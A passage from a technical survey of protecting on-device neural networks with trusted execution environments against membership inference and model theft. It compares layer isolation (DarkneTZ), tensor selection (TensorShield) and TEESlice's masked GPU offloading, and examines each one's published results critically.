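The memory limit restricts how much of a model DarkneTZ can hide. In 2024, Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues noted in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks* that DarkneTZ could fit only the last layer of VGG-7, a fairly small image classifier, in the TEE. They set out to hide the last three layers of larger models on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, where OP-TEE provided 16 MB of working memory. (A different Yang led the work on KV-Shield.)

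They did this by splitting up convolutions. A convolutional layer receives a stack of grids called channels. To produce output channel $n$, it slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over each of the $M$ input channels and adds up the results:

$$O_n = \sum_{m=1}^{M} K_{nm} * I_m$$

Here $I_m$ is an input channel, $K_{nm}$ is the kernel for that pair of channels, and $*$ is the sliding operation. The terms of the sum are independent, so the TEE can take in a few channels and kernels at a time, compute their terms and add them to a running total.

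This saves a lot of memory because software usually prepares for a convolution by copying each patch of the input into its own column. With 3-by-3 kernels, this stores every number about nine times. At four bytes per number, the copies for 64 channels of 224 by 224 numbers would fill 110 MiB, but those for a single channel need only 1.7 MiB. Yang and colleagues also stored each number in one byte instead of four. The splitting keeps the activations between hidden layers secret only if they stay in secure memory until the next layer needs them.

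The next table gives the accuracy of their gradient-based attack, which learns from shadow models how members' gradients differ from those of non-members. Tiny ImageNet is a larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-100.

| Model | Data | Unprotected | DarkneTZ | Last three layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 88.0% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| AlexNet | Tiny ImageNet | 94.1% | 70.7% | 59.1% |
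| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 72.4% | 66.9% |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 75.5% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 85.0% | 60.6% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-20 | Tiny ImageNet | 65.1% | 61.0% | 57.0% |

Yang and colleagues' abstract gives the reductions relative to the unprotected models, such as 28.8 points for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. DarkneTZ had already achieved most of that reduction. The improvement over DarkneTZ ranges from 2.4 points (VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet) to 11.6 points (AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet), and VGG-16 still leaked a lot on both data sets.

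DarkneTZ did worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than in its own, with the attack scoring 65.1% instead of 51.1% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is an accuracy and the other a precision, the two groups trained their own models, and the attackers may differ. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read gradients from the normal world's memory while the model runs, and the attack's remaining success presumably comes from the exposed layers' gradients. But ordinary inference produces no gradients, and an attacker cannot calculate exact ones without the hidden layers. The assumption is more realistic for a phone that is fine-tuning its model, or for an attacker who has built a good substitute for the hidden layers, than for a phone that only makes predictions.

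Yang and colleagues stopped at three layers because hiding more brought no further benefit in their experiments. This is plausible if neighbouring layers leak similar information. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) reports tests of the attack by Nasr and colleagues on each layer separately. The last layer leaked considerably more than the others, and combining several layers gave the attacker little more than using only the last of them. Hiding the final layer would then bring the largest gain, and hiding each further layer a smaller one. Meng and colleagues point out that the most susceptible layer determines how vulnerable the model is, so the remaining risk depends on the most susceptible layer still exposed.

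Suri and colleagues mention a 2024 study by DeAlcala and colleagues in which attacks worked noticeably better on layers near the input than on those near the end of the network. If that holds for a particular model, hiding the last three layers would protect the wrong ones. A developer can find out by attacking each layer before deciding where to divide the model.

### Rounding the weights to confuse an attacker

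Hiding layers does nothing against an attacker who uses only the model's output. DarkneTZ limits that output to a label, but the system by Yang and colleagues returns the full list of confidence scores, so they used quantisation to make the scores less revealing. Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number and multiplies it by a shared scale when the model runs. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2.

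Developers normally choose the scale that changes the model's output the least. Yang and colleagues did this for every layer except the last, trying 100 values between 0.1 and 2 and keeping the one that minimised

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (O_i - \hat{O}_i)^2}$$

where $O_i$ is an entry in the model's output before quantisation and $\hat{O}_i$ is the same entry afterwards. For the last layer, they added the accuracy of a membership attack:

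$$\min_{s}\left(\sqrt{\sum_i (O_i - \hat{O}_i)^2} + \alpha \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{MIA}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the scale and $\text{acc}_{\text{MIA}}$ is the accuracy of an attack that the developer simulates. The simulated attack is a small network that learns to distinguish the outputs for members from those for non-members. It is easy to train because the developer knows which records were in the training set. The weighting factor $\alpha$, which Yang and colleagues set by experiment, determines how much distortion the developer will accept to make the attack less accurate.

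Suppose one scale changes the output by 0.20 and leaves the simulated attack 85% accurate, while another changes the output by 0.25 and reduces the attack's accuracy to 70%. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals are 1.05 and 0.95, so the developer picks the second scale. With $\alpha = 0.2$, they are 0.37 and 0.39, so the developer picks the first.

Quantisation reduced accuracy on test images only slightly, by 0.91 percentage points for AlexNet, 1.33 for VGG-11, 0.53 for VGG-16 and 0.87 for ResNet-20. It also shrank the models to about a quarter of their original size, and a developer can apply it to a finished model without retraining.

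The small loss of accuracy also limits the protection. If the model's labels barely change for members or non-members, the simplest attack, which checks only whether the label is right, should work almost as well as before. Choosing a different scale can blur the difference between scores of 99% and 90%, but it does little to reduce the generalisation gap.

### What if the attacker guesses the right architecture?

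Yang and colleagues report that their method reduced the accuracy of output-based attacks by 18.5 points for AlexNet, 13.4 for VGG-16 and 29.6 for ResNet-20, all on CIFAR-100. These figures combine the effect of the method with the effect of changing the attacker's shadow model, which has the same architecture as the target in the attack on the original model but the wrong one in the attack on the protected model. The full results let us separate the two effects. Each row below uses whichever wrong architecture worked best against the quantised model.

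| Target model | Original, right architecture | Original, wrong architecture | Quantised, wrong architecture | Quantised, right architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 87.7% | 86.7% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| VGG-16 | 87.4% | 78.5% | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 71.7% | 64.8% | 88.9% |

For ResNet-20, guessing the wrong architecture alone accounts for 22.7 of the 29.6 points. An attacker who guesses correctly still reaches 88.9% against the quantised model, a reduction of 5.5 points. For VGG-16, the reduction is 2.9 points. Quantisation reduced the attack's accuracy much more for AlexNet, by 17.8 points even with the right architecture, and for VGG-11, from 87.9% to 77.2%.

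The larger reductions therefore depend on keeping the architecture secret, which would be difficult. The normal world has to run the early layers, so an attacker there can see their types and sizes. These can help identify the network, because few well-known networks begin in exactly the same way. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can work out the whole architecture, or an equivalent one, from the exposed layers and the model's outputs.

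Yang and colleagues encrypt the file that describes the architecture. When the app starts, the TEE decrypts the file into shared memory so that the app can read it. But Yang and colleagues also assume an attacker with full access to the normal world, who could read the decrypted file there too.

An attacker who guesses the wrong architecture may still succeed. An attack using a VGG-16 shadow model reached 88.4% accuracy against the original VGG-11, slightly better than one using a VGG-11 shadow model, probably because the two designs are so similar. The shadow models in these tests also appear to be unquantised. An attacker who knew about the defence could quantise them in the same way before training the attack on them.

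### What three hidden layers cost

Splitting the convolutions saves memory but takes time, because the TEE receives and processes the portions one at a time. The table gives the time for one image on the Raspberry Pi. OP-TEE does not support GPU computation, so all times are for the CPU.

| Model | Original, unprotected | Original, protected | Quantised, unprotected | Quantised, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
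| AlexNet | 4.65 s | 13.06 s | 1.88 s | 6.62 s |
| VGG-11 | 3.97 s | 10.89 s | 1.61 s | 5.53 s |
| VGG-16 | 4.65 s | 11.41 s | 1.88 s | 5.80 s |
| ResNet-20 | 4.19 s | 5.30 s | 1.69 s | 2.27 s |

Hiding three layers made AlexNet 2.8 times as slow. It made the quantised model 3.5 times as slow, increasing its time from 1.88 to 6.62 seconds. The quantised model with protection took only 42% longer than the original model without protection, but that comparison includes the speed-up from quantisation.

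Hiding the last layers of ResNet-20 added 1.11 seconds, compared with 8.41 for AlexNet, because ResNet-20's last layers are small. The protected, quantised version of ResNet-20 was faster than the original. The delay therefore depends less on the number of hidden layers than on how many portions the TEE has to process, and AlexNet's last three layers needed the most.

Some of these timings may be wrong. AlexNet and VGG-16 have identical unprotected times, both before and after quantisation, although VGG-16's weights take up almost six times as much memory. An error there would change the slowdown for one of the two models, but the table would still show that hiding three layers can add far more overhead than the 3% that Mo and colleagues reported for hiding one.

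### The user's photograph stays in the normal world

Hiding only the last layers does not protect the person using the phone. In the digit classifier, layer 0 runs in the normal world, so the program there has to load the input image. An attacker who can read that program's memory can copy the image.

An attacker who can read only the activations, for instance from leftover GPU memory, is also in a strong position, because the layers that reveal the input most directly are left unprotected. Layer 0 turns the image's 2,352 unknown values into 4,704 activations. With the exposed weights, the attacker has twice as many equations as unknowns and may be able to solve for the image almost directly, unless the layer's function $f$ has set too many activations to zero.

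Hiding three layers instead of one, as Yang and colleagues did, changes very little for the user, because the photograph and the first layers' activations are still in the normal world. In its review of earlier work, *Amulet* (2025) describes direct exposure of information from the unprotected layers as the evident drawback of every design that puts only certain layers in the TEE.

Sending each photograph straight from the camera to the TEE would not help either, because DarkneTZ would have to return it to the normal world to run the first layer.

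Hamed Haddadi, who helped develop DarkneTZ, later worked with Abdollahi and colleagues on running models in Arm's protected realms. In their 2025 paper, they call keeping the entire model inside the TEE the most effective protection against privacy attacks. They add that strong guarantees would require securing the whole path from the creation of the input to the use of the output.

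## Does layer isolation hold against an attacker with a public pre-trained model?

Developers rarely train an image classifier from scratch. They usually download a public model pre-trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, then fine-tune it on their own photographs. An attacker can download the same model and use its layers as rough replacements for any layers the phone keeps in the TEE.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a public pre-trained model helps an attacker in a benchmark posted in 2023 and published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They reviewed 15 designs that divide a model between a TEE and a GPU, excluded five that did not fit their threat model, and sorted the other ten into five families. They then attacked one design from each family.

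### Filling in the hidden layers

The attacker builds a surrogate model, a copy of the target pieced together from exposed weights, a public model and queries. Suppose the small ten-class network keeps layer 3 in the TEE. Layers 1 and 2 hold 312,350 of its 312,860 weights and biases, so the attacker is missing only 510 numbers. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the target's architecture, downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent one, and overwrites its weights with all the exposed ones. Only the hidden parts keep their public weights.
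2. The attacker runs some photographs through the phone's model, notes the labels, and trains the surrogate to give the same ones. Zhang and colleagues allowed a number of queries below 1% of the size of the training set, so fewer than 500 for a model trained on 50,000 images.
3. The attacker runs the candidate photograph through the surrogate and reads its confidence scores. A small classifier, trained beforehand on a shadow model, uses the scores to decide whether the photograph was in the target's training set.

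The phone returns only a label, but the attacker runs the surrogate on their own computer and can see every score. These scores can reveal membership because private data shaped the exposed layers. In the small network, layer 2's 50 activations may already separate the classes more cleanly for training photographs than for new ones, and even a roughly fitted layer 3 would then give the training photographs higher confidence. This is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found, that the second-to-last layer leaks almost as much as the last.

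An attacker often can't use a public model's last layer, because ImageNet models typically have 1,000 classes and the target may have ten. When a design hides only that layer, the attacker's success probably comes mostly from retraining. The public weights help the attacker more when the hidden layers are earlier in the network.

### Five ways to divide a model

The benchmark follows the settings in each design's own paper:

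- DarkneTZ hides late layers, here only the final classification layer.
- Serdab hides early layers, here the first four.
- Magnitude hides the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the steps that replace negative numbers with zero.
- SOTER hides a random 20% of the layers, chosen from the middle of the network, and multiplies the weights of the others by a number to conceal their values.
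- ShadowNet sends the convolutional layers to the GPU in disguised form and keeps the steps between them in the TEE.

Only DarkneTZ's designers had tested their system against membership inference. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the benchmark, lists what each design was for. Serdab was meant to protect users' inputs on an untrusted cloud server, while Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet were mainly meant to stop people copying the model. A poor result for these four doesn't contradict their designers, who made no claims about membership inference.

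### How much did each design leak?

Zhang and colleagues trained three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) on each of four data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (photographs in ten classes) and UTKFace (photographs of faces). Each test had equal numbers of members and non-members. The table shows the average result for the 12 combinations, first relative to full shielding and then as an accuracy, followed by one example.

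| Defence | Relative to full shielding | Average attack accuracy | ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 69.6% | 82.75% |
| DarkneTZ | 1.28 | 63.9% | 81.10% |
| Serdab | 1.34 | 67.0% | 82.92% |
| Magnitude | 1.25 | 62.3% | 67.55% |
| SOTER | 1.16 | 58.0% | 76.31% |
| ShadowNet | 1.39 | 69.8% | 83.73% |
| Full shielding | 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.00% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 1.36 for an unprotected model and 1.16 to 1.28 for the five designs, a range that leaves out Serdab and ShadowNet. When Li and colleagues added two deeper networks, bringing the total to 20 combinations, the averages barely changed.

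The ratios can make the differences look smaller than they are, because random guessing already scores 50%. Without protection, the attack beat guessing by 19.6 points. DarkneTZ reduced that advantage by about 29% and SOTER by about 59%. Serdab reduced it by only 13%, probably because the early layers it protects learn general features that change little when a developer fine-tunes a public model, so the attacker's replacements are close to the originals.

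The results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-100, DarkneTZ lowered the attack's accuracy by 15 points for AlexNet but by less than two for ResNet18. SOTER reduced the attack's accuracy from 81.2% to 50.1% for VGG16 but left it at 76.3% for ResNet18. Since SOTER picks its layers at random, chance may explain part of that difference. In a few cases, the attack did slightly better against a protected model than an unprotected one, so differences of a point or two mean little.

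Nearly all the target models had memorised their training data. They labelled almost 100% of training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images was 22 percentage points lower on average. A less overfitted model would probably leak less under every design. The benchmark reports average attack accuracy rather than the share of members identified at a low false-positive rate, so it does not show how often an attacker could be confident about any one person's membership.

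### Removing ShadowNet's disguise

ShadowNet did worst because Zhang and colleagues could undo its obfuscation of the weights almost completely. A convolutional layer has one filter, or block of weights, for each output channel. ShadowNet adds a random mask to every filter, mixes in copies of the masks, shuffles the masked filters and masks together, and sends them to the GPU. The TEE can later subtract each mask's contribution from the results.

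The weakness is that filters share masks. With the recommended settings, a layer with 100 filters uses 20 masks, so the GPU receives 120 shuffled blocks. The attacker subtracts every block from every other. When two blocks contain the same mask $f$, it cancels:

$$(w_i + f) - f = w_i \qquad\qquad (w_i + f) - (w_k + f) = w_i - w_k$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_k$ are two of the original filters. The masks vary far more than real weights do, so the attacker can easily tell that a mask has cancelled when the remaining numbers have a variance below 0.01. The attacker has only 7,140 pairs to check. Some of the results are differences between two filters, which the attacker can discard.

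This recovers the filters but not their order. To restore the order, the attacker compares each filter with those in the same layer of the public model and gives it the position of the closest match. This put more than 95% of the filters in the right place. The appendix shows that the figure refers to positions, although the paper's main text describes the result as recovering 95% of the disguised weights. Retraining on the phone's labels then repairs most of the remaining errors.

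Shuffling the filters failed because fine-tuning had left most of them close to their public originals, which the attacker could use to recover the order. With a model trained from scratch, the attacker would have no originals to compare against, but could still remove the masks.

### Why did DarkneTZ pass its own test?

With the last layer hidden, the attack by Mo and colleagues did barely better than guessing, even though they trained it on 25,000 of the target model's training images, half of the total. They argued that an attacker would struggle to do much better.

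However, they let the attack use only the data left in the normal world, which was the exposed layers' activations and, during fine-tuning, their gradients. The attacker did not replace the hidden layer, so had no confidence scores or loss. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had much less information about the training set but fitted a new last layer and could calculate both. The two studies trained different models and used different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the most likely reason for the gap is that only Zhang and colleagues' attacker replaced the hidden layer.

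Hiding the last layer did interfere with gradients, as DarkneTZ was designed to do. Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack that uses the surrogate's gradients and loss. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the attack's accuracy fell from 89.1% without protection to 72.8% with DarkneTZ, presumably because a replacement layer gives only approximate gradients. But an attack using the same surrogate's confidence scores reached 81.1% accuracy, so a sensible attacker would use those instead.

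### How many late layers are enough?

DarkneTZ can hide more than one layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore moved the boundary towards the input until the membership attack did no better than it did against full shielding. They did the same for the other designs, apart from ShadowNet, which has no such setting. They measured the cost as the share of the model's arithmetic that the TEE has to do. These are the averages for the original 12 combinations:

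| What the TEE hides | Needed against membership inference | Needed against model theft |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers | 16.5% | 82.1% |
| Early layers | 68.5% | 94.9% |
| Largest weights | 56.1% | 90.6% |
| Random middle layers | 42.3% | 95.4% |

This qualifies the benchmark's criticism of layer isolation. For membership inference, DarkneTZ was right to hide the late layers but hid too few of them. Model theft is harder to prevent because any exposed layer can save the thief some retraining. In eight of the 12 cases, hiding late layers stopped theft only when the TEE held the entire model.

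Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that a TEE computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. At that speed, running a model with 16.5% of its arithmetic in the TEE would take about 5.8 times as long as running it all on the GPU. With 82.1% in the TEE, it would take about 25 times as long. These figures exclude data transfer time, and the gap would be smaller on a device whose TEE can use an accelerator.

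A developer cannot adopt 16.5% as a general rule. AlexNet needed 15.8% on all four data sets and ResNet18 needed 24.0%, while VGG16 needed between 3.0% and 21.1%. In the extended study by Li and colleagues, ResNet34 needed 55.5% on CIFAR-100, more than twice what the smaller ResNet18 needed on the same images. The average across all 20 combinations of model and data set was 21.0%. To find the right boundary for a new model, a developer would have to build surrogates and attack them at one boundary after another.

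The answer also depends on the attack. The smaller splits stopped the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on the surrogate's scores and gradients, but they may not stop every attack on the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap between each surrogate's accuracy on the target's training data and its accuracy on new data. Reducing this gap to its level under full shielding required hiding far more layers, with an average of 83% of the arithmetic in the TEE across the 20 combinations. If a gap of 10 points remained, the simplest attack, applied to the surrogate's labels, would be right 55% of the time.

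### Is 50% the right baseline?

The 50% figure for full shielding follows from how the benchmark defines the attack. When the whole model is in the TEE, the attacker has no private weights to copy, so the surrogate starts as an ordinary public model and learns only from a few labels. It has not trained on the target's private photographs, so its confidence scores give almost no information about which photographs the target was trained on.

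But even with every layer in the TEE, the attacker can still check whether the phone labels the candidate photograph correctly. The benchmark's ResNet18 labelled 99.99% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly and 61.69% of new ones. By the formula given earlier, an attacker using only the label could judge membership correctly 69.2% of the time.

The next table applies the same formula to the other models and compares the results with the surrogate attack.

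| Model and data | Label only (formula) | Surrogate attack on DarkneTZ | Attack on unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Average of all 12 combinations | 61.0% | 63.9% | 69.6% |

The label check scores 61.0% on average, or 1.22 times the benchmark's baseline. The surrogate attack on SOTER did worse, with a reported 1.16 times the baseline. The surrogate attack on DarkneTZ also did worse than the label check in six of the 12 cases, including all four with AlexNet.

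A real attacker could choose the better method for each model. Against DarkneTZ, this would give an average accuracy of 66.1%, 5.1 points more than labels alone. With no protection, the difference is 8.6 points. By this measure, hiding the last layer removed about 40% of the extra leakage that comes from exposing the model. In the worst cases, ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the exposed layers still gave the attacker 12 and 14 points more than labels alone.

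The same correction applies when looking for a split that hides enough layers. Hiding more late layers can make the surrogate useless, but the phone's labels still leak as much as before. Reducing that leak requires changing the model's training or its output.

### Choosing individual weights instead of layers

*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the surrogate attack on other models, including MobileNetV2 and ResNet50. Hiding the last layer was often enough to stop membership inference against simple models, but not against complex ones, in which earlier layers also carried a lot of membership information. The best boundary again varied with the model and the data. In one test, hiding four late layers of ResNet18, which held more than 85% of its weights, did not stop an attacker from making a good copy.

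They concluded that depth is a poor guide to what needs hiding, so their own design, TensorShield, selects individual tensors, such as the weights of a single convolution. It scores each one roughly as follows:

$$\text{score} = \text{effect on training loss} \times (1 - \text{similarity to the public model})$$

The first factor estimates how much the updates to a tensor reduced the loss during training, averaged over its weights so that large tensors do not dominate. The second compares heat maps from the private and public models, which show the parts of an image that influence each model's decision. If a tensor produces much the same map in both models, there is little reason to hide it, because the attacker can download something similar.

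The developer then simulates stealing the model, protecting more of the highest-scoring tensors until the thief's copy is at most about one percentage point more accurate than under full shielding. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, protecting about 8% of the weights was enough. To limit membership inference, TensorShield also adds one-time masks to activations that leave the TEE, but only to those whose distributions differ noticeably between members and non-members.

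Sun and colleagues report almost the same protection as full shielding, with much faster inference. On a HiKey 960, a development board with a phone processor, ResNet18 took 0.86 seconds per Tiny ImageNet image, compared with 3.82 seconds when the whole model ran in the TEE. For the smaller CIFAR-100 images, the times were 0.12 and 0.30 seconds. They enlarged the board's secure memory to 64 MB for these tests.

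These results have the same weakness as the benchmark's, because Sun and colleagues also treat 50% as the lowest possible accuracy for a membership attack. They tune the defence against one kind of surrogate attack, so a better attack might extract more from the weights left outside. They consider protecting the user's input unnecessary because the model runs on the user's own device. A malicious app that can read GPU memory could therefore try to reconstruct a photograph from any activations that TensorShield leaves unmasked.

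*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) still describes layer isolation as a lighter alternative to full shielding, and presents a system that can work with existing methods of choosing which layers to isolate. But Zhang and colleagues argue that with all these methods the developer chooses the layers too late, after training on private data has changed weights throughout the model, and can only estimate which weights matter. Their design, TEESlice, divides the model before the private training begins.

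## Can the exposed part be made to hold nothing private?

Fine-tuning normally changes the weights in every layer of a network. Suppose one weight in a public model is 0.40, and training on patients' photographs moves it to 0.43. An attacker who finds 0.43 on the phone can download the public model, subtract, and learn that the private data moved this weight by 0.03. The attacker can do the same for every exposed weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore object to training a model on private data before dividing it.

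TEESlice reverses the order by separating the private layers before training. The developer freezes a public model, called the backbone, and attaches small new layers called slices. Training on private data changes only the slices, which stay in the TEE. An attacker who subtracts the public model's weights from the exposed weights gets zero every time, because the two sets are identical.

A simpler way to split the model before training is to freeze every layer except the last. An earlier design, eNNclave, does roughly this, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it on their models and data sets, accuracy fell by 34% on average. TEESlice avoids most of that loss by adding slices throughout the network.

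### Growing the slices and cutting them back

Each slice is a shortcut that transforms the output of one backbone layer and feeds the result into a later one. It is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it leads to. The developer starts with a slice between every pair of layers less than three steps apart, which makes the model accurate but too large for the TEE.

The model multiplies each slice's output by an importance factor, $\alpha$, which training adjusts along with the slice's weights. The loss function penalises complexity as well as mistakes, which favours small factors for slices that contribute little. The developer then prunes the model:

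1. Remove every slice whose $\alpha$ is below 0.05.
2. Measure the accuracy of the remaining model.
3. If it is above the minimum, save this version and remove a few more slices, starting with the smallest $\alpha$.
4. Retrain, whether or not step 3 removed anything, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the last saved version.

The minimum is 99% of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieves, so if that is 80%, the model must stay above 79.2%. Zhang and colleagues split the training time of an ordinary model equally between the first stage and the pruning.

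The table shows the results for ResNet18.

| Data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Minimum allowed | TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.47% | 94.52% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.94% | 79.14% | 76.79% |
| STL10 | 87.51% | 86.63% | 86.22% |
| UTKFace | 86.97% | 86.10% | 88.24% |

Three of the four models fell below the minimum, which is hard to explain because the procedure saves only versions that meet it. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped by more than three percentage points. The VGG16 results were better, and the average drop for the two networks was less than half a point. In the extended study by Li and colleagues, ResNet34 had the largest drop, from 81.00% to 76.53% on CIFAR-100.

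TEESlice used ResNet18 as the backbone in all these tests, even when the original model was an AlexNet or a VGG16, so it replaces the developer's model instead of protecting it. This can improve accuracy. The replacement for AlexNet scored 61.96% on CIFAR-100, compared with 56.46% for the original, because ResNet18 is a better network.

### Hiding the activations with a one-time mask

The backbone's activations are unsafe to expose even when its weights are frozen. They carry information about the user's photograph and, after the first slice, the slices' private contribution. TEESlice hides the activations with a method that Tramèr and Boneh (2018) developed in *Slalom* for running neural networks on untrusted servers.

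The TEE first rounds the activations $h$ to whole numbers. For each one, it picks a random mask $r$ between 0 and $p - 1$, where $p$ is a large prime number. It adds the mask and keeps only the remainder after division by $p$:

$$\tilde{h} = (h + r) \bmod p$$

The GPU receives $\tilde{h}$ and multiplies it by the public weights $W$. Multiplication by a fixed grid of weights is linear, which means that the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects:

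$$W\tilde{h} \equiv W(h + r) \equiv Wh + Wr \pmod p$$

The TEE has calculated $Wr$ in advance, so it subtracts this from the GPU's answer and is left with $Wh$.

Suppose the activation is 5, the mask is 90, the modulus is 101 and the weight is 3. The TEE sends 5 + 90 = 95 to the GPU, which multiplies it by 3 to get 285 and returns the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 83. The mask's contribution is 3 × 90 = 270, or 68 after taking the remainder. The TEE subtracts 68 from 83 to get 15, which is 3 × 5.

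An attacker who sees 95 learns nothing about the activation, because all the masks are equally likely. The activation could be 5 with a mask of 90, 6 with a mask of 89, or any other value up to 100 with its matching mask. In practice, the TEE produces masks with a cryptographic random-number generator, so the secrecy also depends on the generator.

The modulus must exceed the range of the true output. With an activation of 40, the right answer is 120, but the same calculation gives 19 because remainders return to zero at 101. Zhang and colleagues write that $p$ only has to exceed $2^8$ because they store activations in 8 bits. That is enough to recover the activation itself, but the layer's output is a sum of many products and can be far larger. Tramèr and Boneh require $p$ to be larger than every value in the computation. They used $2^{24} - 3$, about 16.8 million, and rounding reduced accuracy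 by less than 0.5%.

The method does not work for the simple functions between the linear layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The TEE has to compute these itself. They account for only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, but because of them the data must travel to the GPU and back for each linear layer.

Slalom alone would not protect the people in the training data, because it leaves the model's weights readable on the GPU. TEESlice avoids this by putting only public weights there. Combining the two should also protect the user, since even the photograph reaches the GPU in masked form. Zhang and colleagues did not test input reconstruction, but an attacker who sees only properly masked numbers has nothing to reconstruct from. The photograph still has to reach the TEE without passing through a compromised operating system.

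### Why the masks are expensive

The TEE can safely use each mask only once. If it reused the mask of 90 for an activation of 7, it would send 97, and an attacker could subtract the earlier 95 to learn that the two activations differ by 2. Some systems save time by building their masks from a small stored set. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke several such designs in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

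Every photograph therefore needs fresh masks, along with a fresh $Wr$ for every linear layer. Calculating $Wr$ takes as much arithmetic as applying the layer to the photograph, and it can't be done on the GPU because that would expose $r$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's provider could calculate $Wr$, or that the TEE could do so in advance. They leave this calculation out of their running times.

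This is reasonable for an app that checks one mole a month, since the phone can prepare the masks overnight. A camera that classifies every frame would soon use up its supply of masks. Unless someone else provided more, the TEE would then have to do nearly all the arithmetic that TEESlice was meant to move to the GPU. Tramèr and Boneh similarly say that the method suits data that arrives irregularly but needs fast processing on arrival.

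Tramèr and Boneh's method also needs plenty of memory or a fast disk, because it stores the precomputed results encrypted outside the TEE. In their tests, running VGG16 on a single image required moving more than 50 MB between the TEE and the GPU.

### Checking the GPU's arithmetic

An attacker who controls the normal world could return false results instead of merely watching. To detect this without repeating the multiplication, the TEE in both Slalom and TEESlice uses a check that Freivalds published in 1977.

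The TEE picks a secret list of random numbers, $s$, and calculates $\tilde{s} = Ws$ once in advance. When the GPU claims that the output for input $h$ is $y = h^{\top}W$, the TEE removes the mask and tests whether

$$y^{\top} s = h^{\top} \tilde{s}$$

Both sides equal $h^{\top}Ws$ if the answer is right. Suppose the input is (5, 2) and the weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

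The correct output is (23, 9). With $s$ = (2, 7), the TEE has stored $\tilde{s}$ = (13, 22). The left side is 23 × 2 + 9 × 7 = 109, and the right side is 5 × 13 + 2 × 22 = 109. A false output of (24, 9) gives 111 on the left and fails. But a false output of (30, 7) also gives 109, so an attacker who knew $s$ could choose an error that passes.

An attacker who doesn't know $s$ can only guess. If the TEE draws each entry of $s$ from $N$ possible values, a wrong answer passes with probability at most $1/N$. Tramèr and Boneh used about a million values and ran the check twice on each layer. For a 50-layer network, the chance of any false result getting through was less than 1 in 22 billion.

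The check needs one multiplication for each input and each output. For a fully connected layer with 4,096 of each, that is 8,192 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million. Unlike the masks, $s$ can be reused as long as it stays secret.

### What did TEESlice achieve?

In all 12 combinations of model and data set, the surrogate attack from the benchmark described earlier had a membership accuracy of 50.00%, the same as against full shielding. This follows from the design, because the attacker can copy only public weights into the surrogate.

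As with full shielding, the phone's labels can still reveal membership. TEESlice removes only the extra leakage that comes from exposing weights and activations.

On average, the TEE performed 4.95% of the model's arithmetic, with a range from 0.34% for VGG16 to 12.48% for AlexNet. Much of that variation probably reflects the size of the original model used for comparison, since the slices were attached to the same backbone each time. ResNet18, the only like-for-like case, averaged 4.4%. Hiding late layers required the TEE to perform 16.5% of the arithmetic to stop the same membership attack, and it did not protect the early layers' activations or prevent theft of the model.

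Zhang and colleagues measured speed on a desktop PC with an SGX processor and an Nvidia graphics card. Li and colleagues later added a run on the PC's ordinary processor, outside SGX.

| ResNet18 | Images per second |
|---|---|
| Fully shielded in the TEE | 7.67 |
| TEESlice with GPU | 47 to 65, depending on the data set |
| Unprotected, on the CPU | 80 |
| Unprotected, on the GPU | 289 |

TEESlice was six to eight times as fast as full shielding, but took four to six times as long as the unprotected model on a GPU. It was also slower than the unprotected model on the CPU. The paper's average speed-up over full shielding is higher, at 18 times, mainly because of VGG16. Part of that gain comes from replacing a heavy network with ResNet18.

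The small share of arithmetic done in the TEE therefore doesn't predict speed well. Computing the slices took 40% of the running time, moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 36%, and the functions between layers took 21%. Computation on the GPU took less than 3%, so a faster GPU would hardly help.

Memory would be a problem on a phone. Li and colleagues report that TEESlice used 32 to 64 MB inside SGX. The largest secure memory among the TrustZone devices listed earlier was 32 MiB, which would hold only one of Li and colleagues' 20 models.

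### Extending the method to language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that developers of language models already have, resembles TEESlice. It freezes a model's original weights and trains a pair of thin layers beside some of them. For a 768 by 768 grid of weights, the pair might reduce the 768 numbers to 4 and expand them back to 768. The pair then has 6,144 weights, about 1% of the original 589,824.

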